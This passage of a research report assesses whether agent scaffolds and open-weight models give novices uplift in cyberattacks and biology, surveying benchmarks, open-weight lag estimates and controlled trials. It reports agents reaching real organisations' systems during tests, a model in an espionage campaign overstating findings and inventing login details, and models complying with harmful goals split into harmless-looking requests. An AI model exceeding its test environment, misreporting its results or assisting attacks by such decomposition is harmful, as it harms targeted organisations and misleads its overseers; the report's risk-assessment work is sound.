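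There were two large exceptions, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses, partly because it did not continue answers that had reached a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent in two separate runs, so testing only one of these models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

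Forty-five tasks are too few to settle most such questions. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks detect a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks detect a difference of 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from harnesses are smaller than a dozen points, and some are smaller than 5, such as one company's claimed lead of 2.4 points over Claude Code.

### Time limits and faulty tasks

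Some score gaps between scaffolds reflect differences in speed. Terminal-Bench gives agents 89 tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer, each with a time limit. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on it in two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus-2. At the standard limits, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT 5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

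A 20-point advantage at the standard limit would matter to a company that needs an answer by the afternoon. For a person with no deadline, the slower scaffold offers nearly the same capability, and the faster one mainly lets them do more in a week. In the terms used earlier for uplift, the faster scaffold changes the cost and scale of a task that was already possible.

More than half of the failed attempts in the study ran out of time. The share ranged from 18 per cent in Google's Gemini CLI to 68 per cent in Claude Code, so a benchmark's time limit can favour one harness over another.

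Buchanan and colleagues also found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks, such as scoring programs that rejected correct answers. Repairing these tasks barely changed the ranking of 19 agents but moved individual scores by up to 12 points, more than most of the harness effects in *Harness-Bench*. When Shi and colleagues assembled a short list of hard tasks from their 54 benchmarks, reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates because the tasks were broken.

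Spending more does not reliably improve results either. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost less than 10 per cent more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. In *Harness-Bench*, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot harness cost almost three times as much to run as OpenClaw and completed fewer tasks in full.

### A basic loop and an elaborate one

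Nearly all of these experiments compare one working scaffold with another. They don't measure the gain from replacing a chat window with an agent, which is probably the larger gain for a person who cannot program.

Once a model has the basic loop, further software seems to add little to its coding performance. In Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, mini-SWE-agent, which has one tool and no context management, differed from Claude Code by an average of 0.2 points across four models. They also cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness, which found no significant gain in score with the model held fixed, although token use nearly doubled.

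A model without a scaffold can compete with a scaffolded one when the task needs only a written answer. *DAR* (2026) tested reasoning from written rules with and without harnesses. On one set of numerical problems, Claude Code was the best harness for three of four Qwen models, but for weaker models it did not always beat a direct prompt.

If a short loop does almost as well as a large product, keeping the product private would do little to limit anyone who has the loop. But software repair unusually favours a short loop, because an agent can do nearly everything the job requires with a single tool, the command line. Components that carry specialised tools or expertise could matter more in other fields.

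### Security tasks

An early experiment on security tasks suggested that success depended on the model. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran several models in the same short scaffold and tested them on one-day vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that some users have not yet fixed. The agent exploited 87 per cent of the vulnerabilities in the test with GPT-4 and none with any other model. Because the scaffold was the same throughout, it cannot explain the difference by itself, but a test with only one scaffold cannot rule out that this one happened to suit GPT-4.

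According to Siddik (2026), whose *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reviews this literature, the 87 per cent success rate also depended on giving the agent a description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7 per cent. This 80-point drop, with the same model and scaffold, is larger than any scaffold effect in the general benchmarks. If a component had supplied the missing information, the whole gain would have looked like an effect of the scaffold.

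Others have tried to improve the scaffold, often by dividing the work among several agents. Siddik reports that one such system, D-CIPHER, solved 22 per cent of the challenges in a New York University collection, 22.5 per cent in Cybench and 44 per cent in a collection from the training site HackTheBox. All of these are capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The choice of puzzles can therefore double a system's score. Measuring what the extra agents contributed would also require testing a single agent with the same model on the same puzzles.

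Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for scaffolds. In *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which covers 274 papers, they conclude that agents' offensive power comes from the scaffold rather than the base model. Their examples include PentestGPT, which outperformed plain models on two collections of practice targets, and Co-RedTeam, which achieved exploitation rates above 60 per cent with several different models.

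However, their reason is partly that the base model "often refuses the same task when prompted directly", and a refusal is weak evidence about skill. If a model declines a request in a chat window but carries out the same work inside an agent, the scaffold has changed what the model will output, and the model may already have had the knowledge. Shahriar and colleagues do report that safety training transfers imperfectly to agents. The user gets the same result either way, but the developer needs a different remedy, because better safety training can reduce the gain that comes from fewer refusals but would do nothing about a scaffold that makes the model more competent.

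More recently, the AI company Reflection published results for its open-weight model Beam and competing models on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a firm that evaluates the security risks of AI. The agents worked without human help in a general-purpose harness called Mirror and could run up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The weakest model solved 6 challenges and the two strongest solved 31. Most models solved nearly all of the 14 easy challenges, but none solved more than 6 of the 14 hard ones.

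Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark score as "a property of the harness as much as of the model". It lists the tools, prompt, budget and context length among the factors that could change the result, and says a stronger harness could raise Beam's score materially. The harness used, Mirror, had not been tuned for security work. Reflection still considers it unlikely that the harness explains why most of the longest challenges went unsolved. It did not report a run in a second harness to test this judgement, which supports its own rating of the model's cyber risk as limited.

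### From puzzles to live networks

A capture-the-flag challenge has a known solution, and the agent succeeds when it finds the hidden text. The practice machines sit in an isolated network that nobody is defending. Real networks are much larger, may contain no usable flaw, and have staff who can notice an intruder and respond. Reflection gives most of these reasons for treating its puzzles as a rough proxy. Siddik goes further and argues that security benchmarks do not estimate the risk of real attacks. He also argues that they can't be compared with one another, since their tasks, scaffolds and definitions of success all differ.

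Agents have also reached real systems during tests. OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported that agents in a July 2026 security evaluation had reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then reported three cases in which models in an outside firm's test environment reached the systems of real organisations. Siddik treats both accounts as preliminary. They suggest that an isolated puzzle can understate what an agent can do. But the agents belonged to leading developers, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test, so the cases are weak evidence of what an amateur could do with a free framework.

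Researchers also do a lot of repair work before they record a score. Kapoor and colleagues modified scaffolds that would otherwise have failed, often without an error message. Some agents had settings that worked for only one company's models, and a change to OpenAI's service broke several scaffolds at once. Liu and Han had to install a missing program before OpenCode's search tools would work offline. They cite another study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one.

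Those 54 points came from how well the researchers had set up the harness. A novice who downloads the same package has to connect it themselves, and may not realise that a poor result comes from a bad installation. But some packages for novices may be easier to set up than a research benchmark, where the agent has to work with an unfamiliar scoring system. None of these studies had novices install anything.

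### The range of scaffold effects

The table compares the effect of changing the scaffold with the effect of changing the model in the same experiment. All figures are percentage points or points out of 100. Each model effect is the difference between the best and worst models tested.

| Experiment | Changing the scaffold | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Zhang and colleagues) | 34 to 48 | 22, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 |
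| 274 work tasks (Yao and colleagues) | 5 to 9.5 for nine models, 39 for one | 11 to 15 in five harnesses, 33 and 46 in the other two |
| 54 benchmarks (Shi and colleagues) | 9 | 45 |
| 45 hard software repairs (Liu and Han) | Mostly within chance, 14 in one pairing | 51 to 60 |
| Terminal-Bench with GPT 5.4 (Buchanan and colleagues) | 20, most of which disappears with more time | Not compared here |
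| 50 security puzzles (Reflection) | Not tested | 50 |

For most current models, switching between popular general-purpose scaffolds changes the score by less than 10 points, and often by no more than rerunning the same setup would. Larger effects, from 14 to nearly 50 points, appear when the model and scaffold are poorly matched, when time is short, or when a task-specific scaffold replaces a general one. The range for security work is still unknown because the experiments above either used only one scaffold or had no matching run without a scaffold. Offensive frameworks are specialised scaffolds, so the 34-to-48-point gaps on the leaderboard may be a better guide to their effect than the small differences between coding products.

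## Do scaffolds matter less as models improve?

Most of the experiments above compare scaffolds at a single date, so they cannot show whether scaffolds are becoming more or less important. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk assessment, made an early attempt to forecast this from the compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023. It wanted a rate of improvement over time because, once a model's weights are published or leaked, other people keep improving the system by adding enhancements. The estimates were very rough, and SaferAI concluded that the existing data were insufficient. It called for experiments on how well enhancements combine, and for tests on dangerous capabilities in particular.

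Researchers have since run some experiments of this kind, such as Liu's test of 32 combinations of scaffold parts, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the gain from scaffolds over several generations of models. The evidence has not settled whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Some of it suggests that models are learning to do what scaffolds used to do for them. But scaffolds may also become more valuable, because better models can use longer loops, more tools and several agents at once.

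### What models have absorbed

Early scaffolds told the model to draw up a plan, check each step and try again after an error. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they act, now do much of this unprompted. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes them as able to keep track of context and break down complex problems. If developers have trained a model to do these things, software that prompts for them adds little, and a simple loop that calls the model repeatedly should be enough.

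The scores of minimal coding agents fit this account. In Liu and Han's larger test, mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code. The SWE-bench team now uses mini-SWE-agent for a separate leaderboard, where every model gets only a command line and a simple loop, so that it can compare models on equal terms. The original leaderboard did not allow this because its top entries used such different scaffolds.

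In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR tested whether commercial products do better than its own scaffolds. It measured the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes in half of its attempts. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR design in which one agent advises, several propose actions and others rate the proposals. To see how much could be chance, METR recalculated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

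This is good evidence that the polish of commercial scaffolds adds little on these tasks, but weaker evidence that simple scaffolds are enough. Codex is a fairly plain loop. METR's scaffold for GPT-5 was more elaborate, and it did better than Codex in about 85 per cent of the resamples. When METR swapped the scaffolds in preliminary runs, Opus 4.5 did better in the simple loop and GPT-5 in the elaborate one. Some models may therefore still benefit from an elaborate scaffold that others no longer need.

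The test may also have underestimated the commercial products. Their developers expect a person to check in on the work, but METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help when no user was there to reply. METR also used ordinary GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in the Codex scaffold. METR doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon, but nearly doubling it would still be a large gain. Token limits probably didn't hold the products back, since quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result.

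AISI tracked the effect of scaffolds on SWE-bench over a longer period. It compared the strongest model in a basic loop with the strongest model in the best scaffold that outsiders had built by that date. The gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised average success by almost 40 per cent. In the most recent results, on models released up to October 2025, the gap seemed to be narrowing, but AISI could not tell why. Models may now do the scaffolds' work themselves, but the benchmark may also have become too easy to separate good agents from very good ones, or scaffold builders may not have caught up with the newest models.

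AISI found that, historically, even the strongest new models in a basic loop fell short of the best agent of the previous generation. This is some evidence against the view that models quickly absorb what scaffolds add. The comparison somewhat favors scaffolds, because it uses the best of many entries on a public benchmark that their builders could tune them for. Even so, for much of this period, using a good scaffold improved software repair more than waiting for the next model did.

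### Attackers and their scaffolding

Software that keeps a model running for a thousand steps has little value with a weak model, which will usually go wrong early, but a stronger model can use the extra steps. Anthropic's threat analysts expect this to change what makes an attacker dangerous.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

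The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill and the number of techniques, the usual signs of a capable attacker, predicted the risk score poorly, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.27 (1 would be a perfect correlation). How an actor reached the model made no measurable difference to the score. Four in five had used Claude Code, so using a ready-made agent was already normal.

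Accounts that used the model for work inside a network the attacker had already entered tended to score higher. The 54 accounts that used it to move from one machine to others averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues expect such requests to become common and therefore less informative. They predict that attackers will then differ in the scaffolding they build to link the stages of an attack without human help.

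The main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100, although its range of techniques was ordinary. The group behind it used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16 but about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and describes the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so the people behind it were not low-skill actors. The group targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and Anthropic estimates that AI agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one sequence, agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two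 to ten minutes reviewing the result.

The group mostly used existing open-source security tools. It connected these tools to the model through the same protocol that ordinary developers use, and built software that tracked progress and passed results between stages. Anthropic takes this as a sign that attackers' capabilities increasingly come from combining widely available parts.

The case is a weak test of what the scaffold contributed. A state-sponsored group that breaks into government systems would rate highly for threat profile and impact whatever software it used. Guru and colleagues partly checked for this by removing technical skill from the score, which left the top six accounts in the same order. But they had no comparison with the same group using the same model without the framework. The group could presumably have carried out intrusions without AI, so the clearest gain is in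 labour and scale. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject, also treats the model, harness and tools together as the unit of cyber risk.

### Easier to build and more useful to have

Both accounts can be right, because a scaffold does two things. It guides the model, for example by reminding it to plan, and it connects the model to a terminal, files, stored notes and other agents. Training can make the guidance unnecessary, but the model still needs the scaffold for the connections, and a better model can do more with them. The gain from an elaborate scaffold over a basic loop may therefore shrink while the gain from a basic loop over a chat window grows.

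The espionage campaign is an example of the second gain. At its busiest, the system made several requests a second. Nobody could have kept up that pace by copying commands from a chat window, however good the model's advice.

Meanwhile, building a scaffold is taking less skill. The core loop is short, coding agents can write such software on request, and public integrations supply many of the connections to tools. Guru and colleagues warn of a time when low-skill actors can build and run expert-level harnesses, which fits poorly with their prediction that scaffolding will separate the dangerous attackers from the rest. If almost anyone can have an expert-level harness, having one may determine whether someone can attack at all, but it won't set attackers apart for long.

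The campaign's methods did spread quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) found them among every class of actor the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also noted that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the scaffolding. Some operators had gone on to use many agents at once. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes one operation, run partly by undergraduates, in which a lead agent divided the work among others running in parallel. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical misuse. They show that small groups have run such operations, but not how many others tried and failed.

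A downloaded framework also doesn't come with the skilled operators the state-sponsored group had. In the 2025 campaign, the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. Someone with little knowledge of networks might not notice these errors or know what to do about them. Better models may make fewer of them, which would shrink this advantage of skilled operators too.

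### When free components meet a capable free model

As scaffolds become easy to obtain, the model becomes the scarcer part. The most capable models are closed, so people can use them only through the companies that control them. Someone with a free framework can avoid the companies' controls only when an open-weight model becomes good enough to run it. The controls can therefore work only for as long as open-weight models take to match closed ones.

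Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The delay was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

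Others have measured different abilities. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla, which advocates open models, fits a trend to METR's time horizons in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). For security work, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short tasks and long attacks on simulated networks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise an index that combines several security tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which are private.

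| Ability measured | Delay |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Short security tasks, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 5 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks, mid-2026 (AISI) | Just under 7 months |
| Security index, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | 6 to 7 months |
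| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a delay of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model completes twelve-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model completes tasks of about seven hours, also half the time.

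The longer delays on private benchmarks suggest that public scores overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can tune models to tests they can see. Epoch AI's trial of models on its own staff's work also suggests this, since open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. General scores can also overstate a model's cyber skills. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a large gap on cyber exploits.

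It is unclear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI found that the delay on security tasks fell from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. For general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

On the simulated networks, AISI could not tell whether open-weight models stalled because they lacked security skills or because they lost track of a long plan. Components that improve memory and context management might help models keep track of a plan, but would do much less to make up for missing expertise. AISI did not try to optimise the open-weight models or their setup, and thinks its results slightly understate what the models can do.

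These delays are short compared with the life of a free framework. Suppose a framework published in early 2026 worked well only with a model as capable at security tasks as GPT-5.5, which came out that April. At first its users would have needed a closed model, and the company running it could have stopped them. By October, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the security index, just below GPT-5.5's 162, and users could have switched to it without any change to the framework's code. Closed models had reached 171 by then, so defenders with access to them still had better tools.

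The models used in the espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, have been matched in the same way. In AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months after the detection. Those networks had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show that an amateur could repeat the campaign. It does suggest that lack of access to a capable enough model would no longer be the obstacle.

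SaferAI has moved from forecasting enhancements to testing open-weight models directly. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI's 2026 evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, points out that people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. Stronger refusals would therefore offer limited protection.

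Running the largest open-weight models privately takes far more computing power than most people own. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best closed models. An amateur who uses only a home computer may therefore wait longer than the table suggests. The alternatives are to rent hardware or use a copy that another company hosts, which puts the user back under a company's control.

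## What have controlled trials with novices found?

Better components and better open-weight models help a low-skill actor only if that person can get useful work out of them. Researchers have tested this by giving some novices access to AI and others only the internet. Novices with AI did much better on most biology problems that could be solved at a computer. The gains in computer intrusion were less certain, and any gains in laboratory work were too small or uncertain to detect. Nearly all the participants used a chat window and models from 2025 or earlier, so the trials mainly measure what talking to a model adds. Only a few studies, which were less controlled, involve ready-made agents.

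### Computer intrusion with a chatbot

The most direct trial of computer intrusion comes from RAND, a nonprofit research institute, which ran it for the UK AI Security Institute. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could consult models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the rest worked without AI. The practice challenges included three attack chains that run from the first step of an intrusion to the last.

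On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates were generally not statistically significant across skill levels and chains, and Aguirre and colleagues see only limited evidence that novices gained more than technical participants.

A trial of this size can easily miss a gain of 18 points. By the usual calculation, a trial needs about 110 people in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from, say, 30 to 48 per cent. RAND had fewer than 80 in each arm, and only some of them were novices. The result for the easiest chain is therefore compatible with either no uplift or a considerable one. The failures on the harder chains are more informative, because they show that the chatbots' help was not enough for people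 to complete them.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. AI helped less with the later steps, which are the ones an agent could take over. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. Neither speedup was statistically significant, and both figures exclude everyone who failed.

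Safeguards also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured chatbots with their ordinary restrictions, so someone using an open-weight model without them might lose less time.

*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a paper by Che, Poveda and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR, tested whether ten models from four families would help with a harmful goal when each request covered only a harmless-looking part of it. The models rarely refused these requests, although they recognised the danger in another evaluation.

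Che and colleagues then tested how much this help benefited 38 novices, who made 101 attempts at eight tasks. Some attempts used code written by models from mid-2025, and others used only the internet. With the code, participants got 0.88 steps further on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. This is a real gain, but it doesn't mean that more people finished the tasks.

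A second analysis, which combined the effects of the separate tasks, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59 per cent chance, with an interval of 46 to 72 per cent, that a randomly chosen participant with the code would do better than one without it. A chance of 50 per cent would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think eight tasks were probably too few to settle the matter.

They also report that weaker performers gained most. Among people who completed tasks both ways, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers. Part of this may be regression to the mean, since people selected for a poor result tend to do better next time whatever help they get. The finding is consistent with RAND's larger estimate for novices, though neither is strong evidence on its own.

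### The same challenges with an agent

A few months later, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to a ready-made agent, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and otherwise intervened only when a process got stuck. In the earlier trial, people with chatbots had almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours.

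This is a large change, but it doesn't show how much the agent software contributed. Besides the switch from a chat window to an agent, the models were newer and researchers had replaced the novices. The grid described earlier has no results for the old models in an agent or the new models in a chat window. Testing the old models in an agent would have been fairly easy, because Claude Code was already available during the original trial.

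Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges, but this is an inference, since no novice took part in the follow-up. A novice might fail to install the program or to notice that it had stalled. Still, the researchers used hardly any expertise, and a chatbot can help with installation. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to real targets, because nobody defended the practice systems. The researchers recommend that future tests include active defenders.

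AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and structure of its agent for security tasks, and raised the success rate by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the base model. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. Specialists built both agents, so the comparison can't show what a novice would gain by moving from a chat window to an agent. It does suggest that components for security work can greatly reduce the tokens an attack needs, even when they raise the success rate only moderately.

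NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, tested agents on a much larger scale. Of the teams that attempted at least one of its 36 challenges, 120 used AI agents and 958 did not. The agents used tools through the Model Context Protocol, and people oversaw them. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the teams with agents had a significantly higher completion rate. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams made large gains while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes.

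That is the opposite of RAND's pattern. Perhaps a chatbot teaches basics that only novices lack, while an agent is more useful to people who can direct it and notice its mistakes. But the contest did not assign teams at random, so the teams with agents may have differed from the others in skill and effort. The analysis also left out 36 of the 156 registered agent teams because they attempted nothing. If some of those teams could not get their agents to work, the results overstate how useful agents are to a beginner.

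Only one study here looks at a novice using a ready-made security framework, and it has a single participant. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner (2026) followed an undergraduate without hacking experience who used such a framework to attempt challenges from a national competition. The paper combines performance figures with the student's reflections and discusses problems of trust and dependence on the tool. A case study like this can show where a beginner struggles with a framework, but it can't measure uplift because it has no comparison.

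### Biology problems on a screen

The largest measured gains come from biology problems that participants could solve without a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave eight sets of such problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The group with AI could use several chatbots and a research tool that searched the web and wrote reports. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

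Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with the internet alone to just over 17 per cent with AI, an increase of 12 percentage points, or about 3.4-fold. Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in the two groups.

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of AI, objects that the multiplier hides how low the final score was. Even with AI, the novices were wrong about five times in six. This is a fair objection to the headline, but the tests were also very hard. Several required participants to identify every correct statement in a list. On one of these, experts without AI scored only 31 per cent, while novices with AI scored 41 per cent. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.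 However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and doing well on a written test does not show that someone can carry out the work.

The blog post also argues that most of the problems were too harmless to test safeguards. In the trial, 89.6 per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them, but that is weak evidence against the safeguards if the models had no reason to refuse. The post classes only one set of problems as clearly sensitive, and AI made no clear difference on that set, where participants scored 53 per cent with it and 58 per cent without. That result is also hard to interpret, because both groups received the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having AI, and because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions.

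Models alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of problems, models alone scored 49 per cent and assisted novices 25 per cent. The novices evidently either failed to get the best available answers or got them and did not trust them. An agent that acts directly on a model's output might avoid some of this loss. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Assisted novices scored 28 per cent on it and the best model alone scored 21 per cent, but a few participants had found questions from that test online.

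AISI found a similar gain for a longer piece of writing. Non-experts who used leading models to write laboratory instructions had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Without the success rates, this ratio doesn't show how many more people succeeded.

Amazon ran a much larger trial and found less uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) collected hypothetical attack plans from 527 non-experts across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Some participants had only a search engine, some used an unreleased model from the start, and others wrote a plan without the model, then used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers found what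 they call material uplift only for radiological threats. Amazon changed the model and its filters before broader release, and in a retest the model no longer crossed the threshold.

The trial found no material uplift in biology, but its threshold was demanding. The model had to produce a statistically significant gain of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one measure, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising an existing plan. The same experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level for 19 per cent of the biology plans written with AI. No one carried out the plans, so the scores for likely success are experts' predictions.

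The difference in tasks may explain some of the disagreement with Zhang and Knight's results. A test question has a correct answer that a model may be able to supply, whereas a plan requires sound judgement at many points, and one bad step can spoil it. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams wrote plans with or without models from the summer of 2023. That experiment found no significant difference either.

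In November 2026, Reflection reported the newest trial, which tested whether a pre-launch version of its open-weight model Beam helped novices with planning more than Kimi K3 did. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material uplift in biology. The sample was very small and contained a significant outlier, so such a firm negative conclusion is hard to defend. A comparison between two models also can't show by itself how much either model helps beyond what a search engine offers.

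### At the laboratory bench

Some trials have put novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle living cells, liquids and equipment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* includes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no wet-laboratory experience. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI completed a three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had completed the task.

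With so few people, the result is very weak evidence of uplift. If AI made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded either way, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. The observations are more useful than the totals. In preliminary sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use sound and video often told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The later version avoided this mistake, but some users found that its long answers slowed their work.

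Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading chatbots. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five laboratory tasks, and had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The models' safety filters were off, so filter refusals could not hold participants back as they had in RAND's trial.

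Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the main result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than Hong and colleagues had expected. They had planned for success rates of 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

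The intermediate results favour AI slightly. Participants with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The difference was clearest in one of the easier tasks, which 69 per cent completed with AI and 55 per cent without, and which the AI group finished about six days earlier. After seeing the results, the team fitted a model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the rate without AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small loss remains possible but a threefold gain is unlikely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly interprets the data as fairly good evidence against a large effect.

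Participants' experience may explain why the benefit was modest. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. On one task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, and novices would have had trouble noticing. On the only task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more did not do better.

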